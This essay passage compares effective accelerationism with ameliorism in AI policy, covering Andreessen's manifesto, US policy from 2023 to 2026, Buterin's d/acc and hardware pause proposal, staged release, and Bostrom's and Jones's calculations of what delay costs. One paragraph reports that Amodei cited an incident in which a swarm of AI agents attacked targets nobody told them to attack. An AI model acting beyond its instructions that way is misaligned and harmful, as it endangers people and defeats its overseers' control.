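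These ends and some of the language are much like an ameliorist's. Andreessen denies being a utopian, wants people to test ideas empirically and speaks of "making things better as we go". Meyer (2023) disputes that denial in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has a point, because Andreessen believes that technology can solve every material problem, yet claims to follow the economist Thomas Sowell, who is known for saying that there are no solutions, only trade-offs.

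Andreessen and the ameliorists disagree mainly about means. An ameliorist wants to try a new drug on a few hundred people before anyone sells it to millions, and a regulator who can stop the sale. Andreessen relies on "market discipline", under which sellers who displease their customers must learn from it or leave the market. Under this system, as under Verdon's local control loops, nobody has the job of protecting people who are not party to the sale.

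Andreessen is also certain that people "will always be the masters of technology". Land thinks capital is in control and humanity is its temporary host. Andreessen calls Land a patron saint but doesn't explain why Land is wrong about this, so readers have to rely largely on trust that people will stay in control of technology.

### From the manifesto to the White House

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful AI models to the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, calling it an obstacle to innovation. Later that month Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced that they were backing Donald Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) recalls their claim that they would support any candidate who favoured their "little tech" agenda, meaning policies that help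 start-ups. The encyclopedia article on the manifesto cites a *New York Times* report that Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires had also pushed Andreessen towards Trump.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The administration's action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on 23 July 2025 with more than ninety measures. It called for faster permits for data centres, support for open models (which anyone can download and modify) and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. But it also called for research into how AI systems work and for checks on whether they could help someone build biological weapons. Like e/acc, the plan favours developing AI quickly, but it aims for the United States to win, whereas Verdon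 wants AI to spread as widely as possible.

Attempts to override state AI laws were less successful. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025, in which he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so much of the decision remained with the courts and Congress.

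The industry also put money into elections. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light national AI rules. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to an opposing group.

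Then the government itself interfered with AI. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) recalls that it pulled Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The interruption did not last, since by September Vonk was writing with the help of the model's successor, Fable 5.1. Techdirt nevertheless concluded that investors like Andreessen had wanted access and power all along. This is hard to prove, since people can sincerely want less regulation and also enjoy having access to the president. But the episode shows that a politician who opposes rules for AI may still interfere with it.

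### Who calls themselves e/acc

In June 2026 Verdon gave a long interview to the physicist Steve Hsu and the film-maker John Greer for a documentary, *Machine God*. Hsu described people like Verdon as "dreamers" and their opponents as "doomers". Verdon named Andreessen, Garry Tan and the investor Balaji Srinivasan among those who had made e/acc their camp. He also described Elon Musk's pitch for SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel", but sharing an ambition is not the same as joining the movement. The main figures differ a good deal:

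| Person | Relation to e/acc | Position on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon | Co-founder | Wants no AI regulation for now |
| Garry Tan | Endorses it | Wants speed for the sake of human abundance |
| Marc Andreessen | Endorses it and honours its founders | Thinks any slowing down costs lives |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Shares much of the policy | Prefers product liability to government approval |
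| Greg Brockman | Helped fund a committee with similar aims | Proposed limits on superintelligence in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Shares the ambition to expand into space | Signed a call for a pause in 2023, founded an AI company the same year and backed slowing down in September 2026 |

The examples of Brockman and Musk show why campaign donations and business plans are poor evidence of belief in e/acc. A company can oppose fifty different state laws because they are a nuisance and still want a national limit on the pace of AI development.

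### Markets, safeguards and the concentration of power

The economist Luigi Zingales, a host of Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, sums up accelerationism as the belief that technology is our only saviour and that "we should let it rip". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objects to betting the economy and democracy on the belief that superintelligent AI will solve every problem. The main weakness of this faith in technology and markets is that it leaves out social innovation (new ways of organising people) and safeguards against harm.

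Andreessen's own examples of technology solving problems also depended on governments and other institutions. He credits the Green Revolution with ending starvation, the internet with ending isolation and vaccines with ending pandemics. Foundations and governments paid for much of the Green Revolution's plant breeding, and the US Defense Department paid for the early internet. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but people kept dying of the disease until the 1970s. A World Health Organization campaign, backed by both the United States and the Soviet Union, finally ended the disease by sending workers to trace each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it.

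Accelerationists reply that safeguards put too much power in too few hands. Verdon and Hsu's version of the argument goes like this:

1. A ban on dangerous AI has to cover the whole world. If Singapore stayed out and kept building, Singapore would win.
2. Only something like a world government could enforce such a ban, down to "every person in a basement".
3. Such power attracts people who want it for themselves, even if its founders mean well.
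4. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI could use it to manipulate public opinion, so voters could never remove them.

Verdon considers a large gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger, whether a company or a country holds the lead. He wants open models, competing laboratories and, eventually, a personal AI for everyone. He compares this to the American right to bear arms and proposes a "Second Amendment" for computing power.

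The third and fourth steps deserve to be taken seriously. Governments have abused surveillance before, and an AI that could predict what persuades people would be a powerful tool for a dictator. The second step is weaker. Companies train the most powerful models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so governments could enforce a treaty by monitoring chips and large data centres, without inspecting basements. Countries have limited nuclear tests without forming a world government. But monitoring would get harder if training became much cheaper, and some countries would probably try to cheat.

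Regulation can also entrench big companies. A £5 million safety audit is negligible for a firm with £50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with £10 million. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Power can become concentrated without much regulation. 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese summary of an interview with Sacks, reports that he describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. If he is right, the duopoly formed in a market with few rules specific to AI, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can afford to compete.

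Open models are the accelerationists' most practical answer to this. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks points out that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, built on a free Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Releasing a model openly spreads power, but it also spreads dangerous abilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Verdon answers that better AI will protect computer systems and bodies against worse AI. Vitalik Buterin's rival programme, d/acc, would give such defences a head start because it doesn't assume they will keep up.

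Hsu suggested to Verdon that they compromise by taking as much variance as possible while reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Verdon refused, saying that the extremes that produce catastrophes also produce disruptive inventions. Yet his own industry routinely separates extreme gains from extreme losses. A venture capitalist can gain a thousand times the money invested in a start-up but can't lose more than the amount invested.

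He also compared AI to the stock market, where people who take calculated risks grow richer than those who stay out. The strategy works only while losses leave something to reinvest. If each bet doubled a gambler's fortune 95 per cent of the time and wiped it out otherwise, the average fortune after 20 bets would be about 376,000 times its original size, but nearly two-thirds of the gamblers would have nothing.

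### The calls to slow down in late 2026

Some people think e/acc has faded, but Verdon told Greer that "we won, right? At least for now". He added that the pendulum might be swinging back. He had never wanted a careful debate on Twitter, and his Beff Jezos persona was an "instrumental character" who took the position furthest from AI safety to pull public opinion, and then policy, away from it. By that standard, the movement could succeed even if fewer people used its name. Its investors have not disowned it, and on 1 January 2026 a16z reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

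In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. *阿莫迪的响指*, a Chinese commentary by 锦缎 (2026), reports that Musk answered "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed. Amodei's reasons included an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Verdon had argued in June that today's machines have little interest in their own survival, but these agents did damage without needing such an interest.

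The same commentary points to a possible commercial motive, since Anthropic's growth had slowed shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. It suggests that outside inspectors could work like a banking licence, which reassures customers and keeps competitors out. This applies the accelerationists' argument about concentrated power to business, and it may be correct even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

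Sacks replied within a day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to keep them in check. *Hey Dario* (2026), by the Washington Free Beacon's conservative editors, called Amodei possibly "the most annoying CEO in the country".

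Liability has the advantage of needing no licence and leaving engineers free to choose how to make their products safe. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth £500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing £5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £5 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only £500 million, so it has a reason to spend far too little on prevention. Liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that worry Amodei most.

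The companies made more detailed proposals in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Altman said the limits "can increase over time" as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

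Amodei published a second essay the same day. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

None of this would stop AI development. Altman still thinks it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) criticises Amodei for this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that making superintelligence safe will take many years and an agreement with China. When Greer asked about a pause, Verdon replied that America and China would secretly carry on even if they agreed to one.

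An accelerationist could even support a modest speed limit. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If a six-week delay prevented an accident that would have led governments to ban new models for five years, advanced AI would arrive sooner. Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example, fits this reasoning fairly well, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against it.

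Verdon's views have moved slightly in this direction. He said he used to favour pure decentralisation but now sees a need for some balance. Since little information reaches the top of a large system, he thinks the top should send few instructions back down, much as the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He still wants no AI regulation until people understand the technology better. But a waiting period or a limit on perplexity is also a single number, so he can hardly dismiss either as central planning.

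## Ameliorism: gradual improvement as a policy

Verdon's comparison of AI policy with the Federal Reserve would appeal to many people who reject e/acc. A central bank moves its interest rate by perhaps a quarter of a percentage point, watches prices and jobs for a few weeks, and then raises it, lowers it or leaves it alone. Ameliorists want most policy to work like this.

"Ameliorism" is a rare word for what philosophers nearly always call "meliorism", from the Latin *melior* ("better"). The novelist George Eliot believed she had coined "meliorist", though at least one writer had used it before her. No well-known author seems to have contrasted ameliorism with accelerationism by name, and some descriptions blur the two. A reference entry from EBSCO, a library database supplier, describes accelerationism in terms few accelerationists would accept, as the theory that political change is inevitable,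 often painful and generally beneficial, bringing "a gradual increase in quality of life".

Ameliorism is a form of accelerationism only in a weak sense. Ameliorists often want improvements sooner, but they insist on checking each step and being able to reverse it. Checking can be quick. In March 2020 British doctors started the RECOVERY trial, which assigned Covid-19 patients to different treatments at random. By the middle of June they knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which hospitals in many countries were using, did not save lives. Giving every promising drug to every patient in March would have been faster, but the doctors would have learned much less about which drugs worked.

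### William James's middle way

The American philosopher William James gave meliorism its best-known form in *Pragmatism* (1907). He wrote that optimists think the world's salvation is inevitable, pessimists think it is impossible, and meliorists think it is possible and becomes more likely as people bring about the conditions for it. James left "salvation" vague so that readers could fill in their own ideals. He imagined a creator offering people a place in a world whose salvation depends on everyone doing their best, and thought most healthy-minded people would accept.

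James's point was partly about motivation, since people who are certain of success or failure have little reason to try. Danaher makes a similar distinction for technology in *Techno-Optimism*. He defines optimism as the view that good prevails over bad, and points out that an optimist can also be a fatalist who expects technology to rescue flawed humans whatever they do. He concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form, which depends on human agency, may be defensible. This modest form is close to James's meliorism.

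Meliorists don't have to be optimists in Danaher's sense. He imagines a bad world whose only improvement is that everyone gets an extra ice cream every week, and says that this would not justify optimism. A meliorist could agree that the world was still bad and still work for that improvement. Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, holds that the world is much better than it was, is awful, and can be much better. All three can be true at once. Child deaths, for example, have become much rarer everywhere but are still far more common in poor countries than in rich ones.

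### Popper's case for small steps

James explained why people should try to improve the world but said little about how. The philosopher Karl Popper took up that question in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts.

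Popper's main argument for gradual reform is that it makes mistakes easier to identify. If a government changes one thing and the results are bad, it has a good idea of what to change back. If it changes ten things at once, each may have helped or harmed, and the overall result does little to show which did. Popper also thought that blueprints for society lead to repression. A large plan upsets many people and takes years to finish, so its leaders have to ignore or silence the complaints that would reveal their mistakes. He advised reformers to fight the worst evils instead of pursuing the greatest good, since people agree much more readily that hunger is bad than on what an ideal society would look like.

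China has tried both sweeping and piecemeal reform. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government merged farms into huge communes, imposed new planting methods and sent farm workers to make steel, all within about a year. Local officials were afraid to report bad harvests and falsely reported good ones, so the state took grain that villagers needed to eat, and tens of millions of people starved. Twenty years later, some villages in Anhui province began dividing their land among households. Harvests rose, other provinces copied them, and the government gradually allowed the practice everywhere. The government also tried foreign investment in a few coastal zones before extending it to the rest of the country. The economy then grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades, so piecemeal reform is not necessarily slow.

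But large changes sometimes work too. Poland freed most of its prices and opened its trade on a single day, 1 January 1990, and recovered sooner than most of its neighbours. Economists still argue about which measures caused the recovery, as Popper would have expected, but the recovery itself probably matters more to most Poles than knowing its cause.

Popper's argument also depends on somebody being in charge of the change. A government can decide to reform the courts this year and the schools next year, but nobody decides the order in which inventions will arrive, unless people find some way to influence it.

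### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin has the most developed proposal for doing so. He co-founded Ethereum, a network that keeps a shared record of payments and contracts without a central owner. In *My techno-optimism*, published six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that the benefits of technology are enormous and that even ten years of delay would do great harm. He pointed out that the gains in life expectancy over the past century far exceed the losses from both world wars. But he also wrote that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead technology in the right direction.

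Buterin uses environmental examples to argue that new technology often solves the problems older technology caused, but only when people make an effort. Besides the ozone treaty, he mentions solar panels, which became cheap after decades in which engineers worked on them and governments paid for the research because they were worried about the climate. He credits this to deliberate action rather than to the "techno-capital machine" that Andreessen had praised.

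He calls his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. The idea of differential development came from effective altruists, who had proposed it as a way to reduce the risk of disaster. Buterin added the emphasis on spreading power. He argues that open and democratic societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy people end up accepting a strong ruler for protection. He would speed up defences of four kinds:

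| Field | Main danger | What d/acc would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Robust infrastructure, satellite internet, ways to live without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Natural or engineered pandemics | Clean indoor air, cheap tests, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Computer security | Hacking and surveillance | Secure phone chips, safer operating systems, proofs of identity that reveal nothing else |
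| Information | Fraud and falsehood | Prediction markets, and fact-checks that users of opposing politics both approve |

The biological defences are probably the most convincing. Suppose each person with a new virus infects two others. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infections would have 102,400 new cases. If clean air and quick tests prevented 55 per cent of infections, each person would infect 0.9 others, and the tenth round would have 35. Nobody would need to order a lockdown, and air filters would be hard to use as weapons.

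Other technologies are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. An AI system that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair the flaws or exploit them. Buterin admits that the boundary is blurred, but thinks that "freedom" and "equality" are blurred in the same way and are still worth having. His comparison is fair, but general-purpose AI, the technology he worries about most, is clearly one of the hard cases.

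The list of what d/acc would hold back is shorter. Buterin wants to discourage technologies that favour attackers, and he is uneasy about e/acc supporters' enthusiasm for weapons, which he thinks relies on America always being on the right side. Above all, he wants to avoid superintelligent AI that acts independently of people. He expects humans would end up as its pets even if it were friendly. He would rather build tools that people control closely, then connect them to the brain, and perhaps eventually merge people with machines. This last part of the plan is hardly ameliorist, since he concedes that some steps are irreversible.

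### Funding, liability and a pause button

In 2023 Buterin relied mainly on money and the culture of people who build technology. He had helped to fund research on air quality, vaccines and Covid-19 tests, and he wanted to give programmers a better message than "you should just stop". *reply to vitalik on d acc*, a response on LessWrong, objects that this works only while Buterin's followers build the right things and admire others who do, perhaps for centuries. Incentives often shape culture, so this admiration may not last if dangerous technology pays better.

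One of Buterin's answers is to change financial incentives. Clean air benefits everyone in a building, including people who did not pay for it, so companies tend to supply too little of it. He has promoted quadratic funding, a scheme in which a common fund tops up small donations. In the basic version, the organisers add up the square roots of all the donations to a project and square the total. If 100 people give £1 each, the project gets £10,000, of which the fund pays £9,900, whereas the fund adds nothing to a single donation of £100. Projects with wide support therefore get much more than those with one rich backer, and no committee has to choose between them. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, acknowledges the complaint that such schemes turn into popularity contests, in which useful but obscure work gets little money.

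In the same essay, published in January 2025, Buterin responded to the criticism he found most compelling. AI safety researchers had told him that better defences would be enough if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that it might be only six, so someone also had to slow down the dangerous work. He proposed two measures.

His first choice was legal liability. He would place much of it on the people who use AI, because they decide what it does, and some on the companies that develop or supply it, because they can afford to pay. More unusually, he suggested that the owners of any computers or machines an AI takes over during a disaster should also be liable. This would give banks and power companies a strong reason to secure their systems, but it would also allow people to sue a hospital because somebody else's AI had broken into it, and few courts would want to allow that.

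If liability were not enough, he would add a way to pause AI worldwide. Manufacturers would build a small security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into home computers. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week, each from a different international body. If the bodies stopped signing, the world's available computing power would fall by 90 to 99 per cent, possibly for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could exempt its own army.

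This is an ameliorist design, since it would impose little burden until someone needed it and the bodies could end the pause by signing again. But because all three signatures are necessary, each body could veto the use of most of the world's AI, which is a lot of power for one body to hold under a programme meant to spread power. Machines already in use would also lack the chip. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects laptops to be able to do whatever today's supercomputers can in about five years, so the time gained is useful only if people use it to work on defences.

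### Buterin's later disputes

In March 2026 Buterin debated Verdon on an a16z crypto podcast, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon repeated his argument that competition keeps power spread out, while Buterin compared control of the best AI by one company or state to a nuclear monopoly. Buterin's experience with Ethereum is evidence against Verdon's argument. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 per cent of an important part of the network, and its share fell below 45 per cent only after people campaigned for alternatives.

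By November Buterin was arguing with people on the side of AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended what he called "plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead of their competitors, use their lead to make a powerful AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replies that this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race, because everyone in a race thinks they are the good side. He prefers rules that still work when opponents follow them too. He gives his own view only "medium confidence".

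Plan C also fits poorly with trial and error, because the company would test its AI in private, under time pressure, and then make one very large change to the world. Alexander's best defence is that the alternative may be worse, since a careful company that drops out leaves the race to careless ones. Buterin's own alternatives, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), include open access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access is also hard to reconcile with trial and error, because releasing a model is irreversible.

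### Crawford's techno-humanism

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, reaches similar conclusions without sorting technologies into attack and defence. He began publishing *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* online in 2024. Crawford uses "techno-humanism" to mean that progress is good because it helps people live better lives and gives them more control over their lives. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had earlier used the term differently, for the project of upgrading human beings so that they still matter in a world of clever machines.

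Crawford had already described the attitude in 2021, calling it "solutionism". He recommended admitting that problems are real and setting out to solve them, rather than becoming complacent, as optimists can, or giving up, as pessimists can. This is James's meliorism, addressed to engineers. Crawford treats safety as a product of progress, like speed or comfort, so he thinks inventors should work on it and take pride in it.

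Crawford can be an ameliorist without supporting more regulation. He has endorsed criticism of the American rule that nuclear plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Whenever reactors become cheaper, regulators can decide that more protection is now reasonable, so the savings disappear. An ameliorist who finds that a rule causes more deaths than it prevents should want to loosen it, and Crawford and Andreessen could agree on this.

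Both would still disagree with the *Notes*, because they would regard a galaxy full of intelligent machines but empty of people as a failure.

### Releasing an AI system in stages

A hypothetical law makes the disagreement with e/acc more precise. It would require a company with a powerful new AI model to offer it to 10,000 vetted users for a month, then to a million people for another month, and only then to everybody. If the model caused serious harm at any stage, the company would have to go back and fix it.

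An ameliorist would probably support releasing a model in stages, starting with hospitals, banks and security researchers, who could repair their systems before criminals got access. They would also want to know how much they could learn from each stage. If 10,000 people use the model and nothing serious happens, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 users in 10,000 will have a serious incident. With 100 million users, that rate would still allow about 30,000 incidents. A month without a serious incident among a million users would lower the figure to about 300. The later stages are therefore useful, although ameliorists would learn little from either stage about the risk of a very rare catastrophe, or about people who behave well until everyone has access.

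An e/acc supporter might not mind the stages, since software companies often release products to a few users first and bayeslord approves of reliability engineering. The supporter would object to requiring them by law, because two months of delay would keep a useful tool from millions of people and give the vetted users a head start. Officials who are blamed for accidents but not for delays would also be tempted to add a third month. Buterin has the same worry about drug regulators, who in his view take twenty deaths in an experiment more seriously than 200,000 deaths from a late treatment.

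In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, because it feared that people would use the largest one for spam and fake news. Two graduate students released their own copy in August. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model in November. An e/acc supporter can argue that the delay achieved nothing, while an ameliorist can argue that it did little harm and let OpenAI learn that the danger was small. Staged release does work better when outsiders cannot copy the model in the meantime.

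California then tried to pass a similar law, SB-1047, which would have required safety tests before release for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Buterin did not think the bill threatened open models, but he noticed that its threshold was quickly going out of date. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. An e/acc supporter would say this shows that legislators cannot keep up. An ameliorist would answer that the law needed a threshold that officials could revise every year.

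The two might therefore agree on how to release a particular model but disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop the release. They would also disagree about how much risk justifies two months' delay, which Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have tried to calculate.

### Steps that stop at a local best

Gradual reform can get stuck in the same way as someone walking uphill in thick fog. The walker will reach the top of a hill, but it may be a small hill next to a mountain. Every step from there leads down, so a person who only takes steps that improve things will stay where they are.

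Gradual reform tends to miss improvements when two changes help only in combination. Charging people to drive into a city centre mostly annoys them if there are too few buses, and extra buses get stuck if nothing is done about traffic. A reformer who tried each measure separately would reject both. Stockholm combined them, adding bus services in August 2005 and charging drivers from January to July 2006, and traffic across the edge of the centre fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but in September, after it had ended, they voted to bring it back.

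A single reform can be quite large if people can still measure its effects and undo it. Trying different policy packages in different cities also helps, since some of the packages may be close to a much better set of policies. Ameliorists can use Verdon's argument for variety to support such trials.

Some changes cannot be made gradually. When Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, all traffic had to switch at once, so the whole country changed over early one Sunday morning after years of preparation. Ameliorists have to accept a few such changes, and can only ask for good evidence that the new arrangement will be better.

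Left accelerationists think capitalism is a local optimum, so gradual improvements within it cannot lead to the much better system they believe is possible. *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, describes their starting point as a "frenetic standstill", in which everything speeds up and nothing changes, and their remedy as accelerating through and beyond capitalism. This is why the 2013 manifesto is so scornful of local projects. Popper would reply that they can't see where they are going either. They may be right that a much better system is possible, but they have never seen it, and many people have died in pursuit of ideal societies that turned out to be impossible.

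### Reforms that keep a bad system going

Slavery is a harder case for ameliorism. In 1823 the British government adopted a policy of "amelioration" for its Caribbean colonies. Owners were to flog enslaved people less and allow them religious instruction, while slavery would continue until some unspecified date. The colonial assemblies mostly resisted or weakened even this. The following year Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, argued in *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* that talk of gradual change was serving the slaveholders. Parliament voted to end slavery only in 1833, after a large revolt in Jamaica.

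Heyrick was right to call for immediate abolition, because when a practice is plainly a great wrong and people know how to stop it, there is little left to learn by experiment. Popper's own advice to attack the worst evils supports the same conclusion. An ameliorist can say that Parliament tried a small step, saw it fail and took a bigger one, but some 800,000 people were still enslaved in the meantime, and nobody had asked them how fast slavery should end.

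This does not mean that reforms generally protect bad systems. Much depends on whether a reform gives the people it is meant to help more power to demand further reforms. Votes and trade unions do this, as Bernstein argued, but a rule about flogging that slaveholders enforced did not. Heyrick wanted to reduce suffering immediately, so her impatience does not support the hope that things will get worse.

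Militant accelerationists hope conditions will get worse. The white supremacist who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had written that gradual change would never bring victory and that comfort was an enemy of revolution. Heyrick, by contrast, objected to small reforms because they did too little for the people they were supposed to help.

### Too slow for fast technology

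Another reason Land rejects gradualism is that he thinks it cannot keep up. He advises anyone still making up their mind about accelerationism to hurry, and expects that "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently".

This objection is serious whenever testing takes longer than the time between new models. If a thorough safety study takes six months and companies release a new model every two, the model is three versions out of date when the results arrive. Ameliorists can shorten the study or lengthen the time between releases. The RECOVERY trial got its first answers in about three months, partly because its organisers kept the paperwork short and worked through hospitals that were already treating the patients. AI systems can also do some of the testing. If faster testing is not enough, a waiting period or Buterin's pause would let the testers catch up, provided governments had set it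 up in advance.

Neither remedy helps if the first mistake leaves no chance to recover. To avoid such a mistake, an ameliorist has to be cautious in advance, and may give up some of the benefits of speed without ever finding out whether the caution was necessary.

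## What delay costs: calculations by Bostrom and Jones

Supporters of e/acc think caution about AI will lead to more deaths, while ameliorists think haste will. A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for either side to be right. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. Suppose advanced AI would either end all these deaths as soon as it arrived or kill everyone. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. It would save lives on average only if a year of safety work cut the risk of everyone's death by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

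If the risk today is 10 per cent, launching AI now would kill 800 million people on average. A year of safety work that cut the risk to 8 per cent would lower the average to about 695 million, including the 60 million who would die during the wait. If the work cut the risk only to 9.5 per cent, the average would rise to about 814 million, and launching now would be better. If the risk is already below 0.75 per cent, a full year's delay would lead to more deaths on average than it prevents, however good the safety work is.

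A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it. If Anthropic's delay in training its next model put off the end of disease by six weeks, about 7 million people would die in the meantime, and the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to make up for those deaths.

### Years of life and future people

AI might prevent only some deaths. If it prevented a third of them, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

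Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the figure further, because many of the people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI cured diseases without stopping ageing, and gave each person it saved ten more years. A year's delay would then mean the loss of 600 million years of life. But the average person has about 40 years left, so each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 3.2 billion years, and the break-even falls to about 0.19 points. If AI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old and a child would both have centuries to lose, and the break-even would return to about 0.75 points.

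The estimated loss from delay is much larger if future people are counted. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an argument for haste. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, settling them a century late would mean that about 10²³ people never lived, or more than ten trillion for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

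Bostrom then argued that extinction would be far worse than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His definition of existential risk includes anything that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

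| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI prevents a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| AI gives each person it saves ten more years, and years of life count | 0.19 points |
| AI stops ageing, and years of life count | about 0.75 points |
| All possible future people count | about 0.0000001 points |

Verdon, a founder of e/acc, wants to fill the galaxy with intelligence, but Bostrom's calculation suggests that someone with this goal should care about safety far more than speed. Verdon can avoid this conclusion if existential risk is practically zero, or if machines that replaced humanity would serve the goal equally well. Andreessen's argument that delay kills people alive today is a much better reason to hurry.

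But few people would accept everything that follows from counting all possible future people. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that, by this argument, governments should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to the present generation, which democratic governments cannot do. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

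Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who already exist. He wrote that people with this view cannot always put safety first, because those now alive will benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming rich. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society has to decide how long to run it. Jones made these figures up to show how the trade-off works.

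In Jones's model, how long people should run the AI depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. For an average American the ratio is about six, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten.

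How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while if gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

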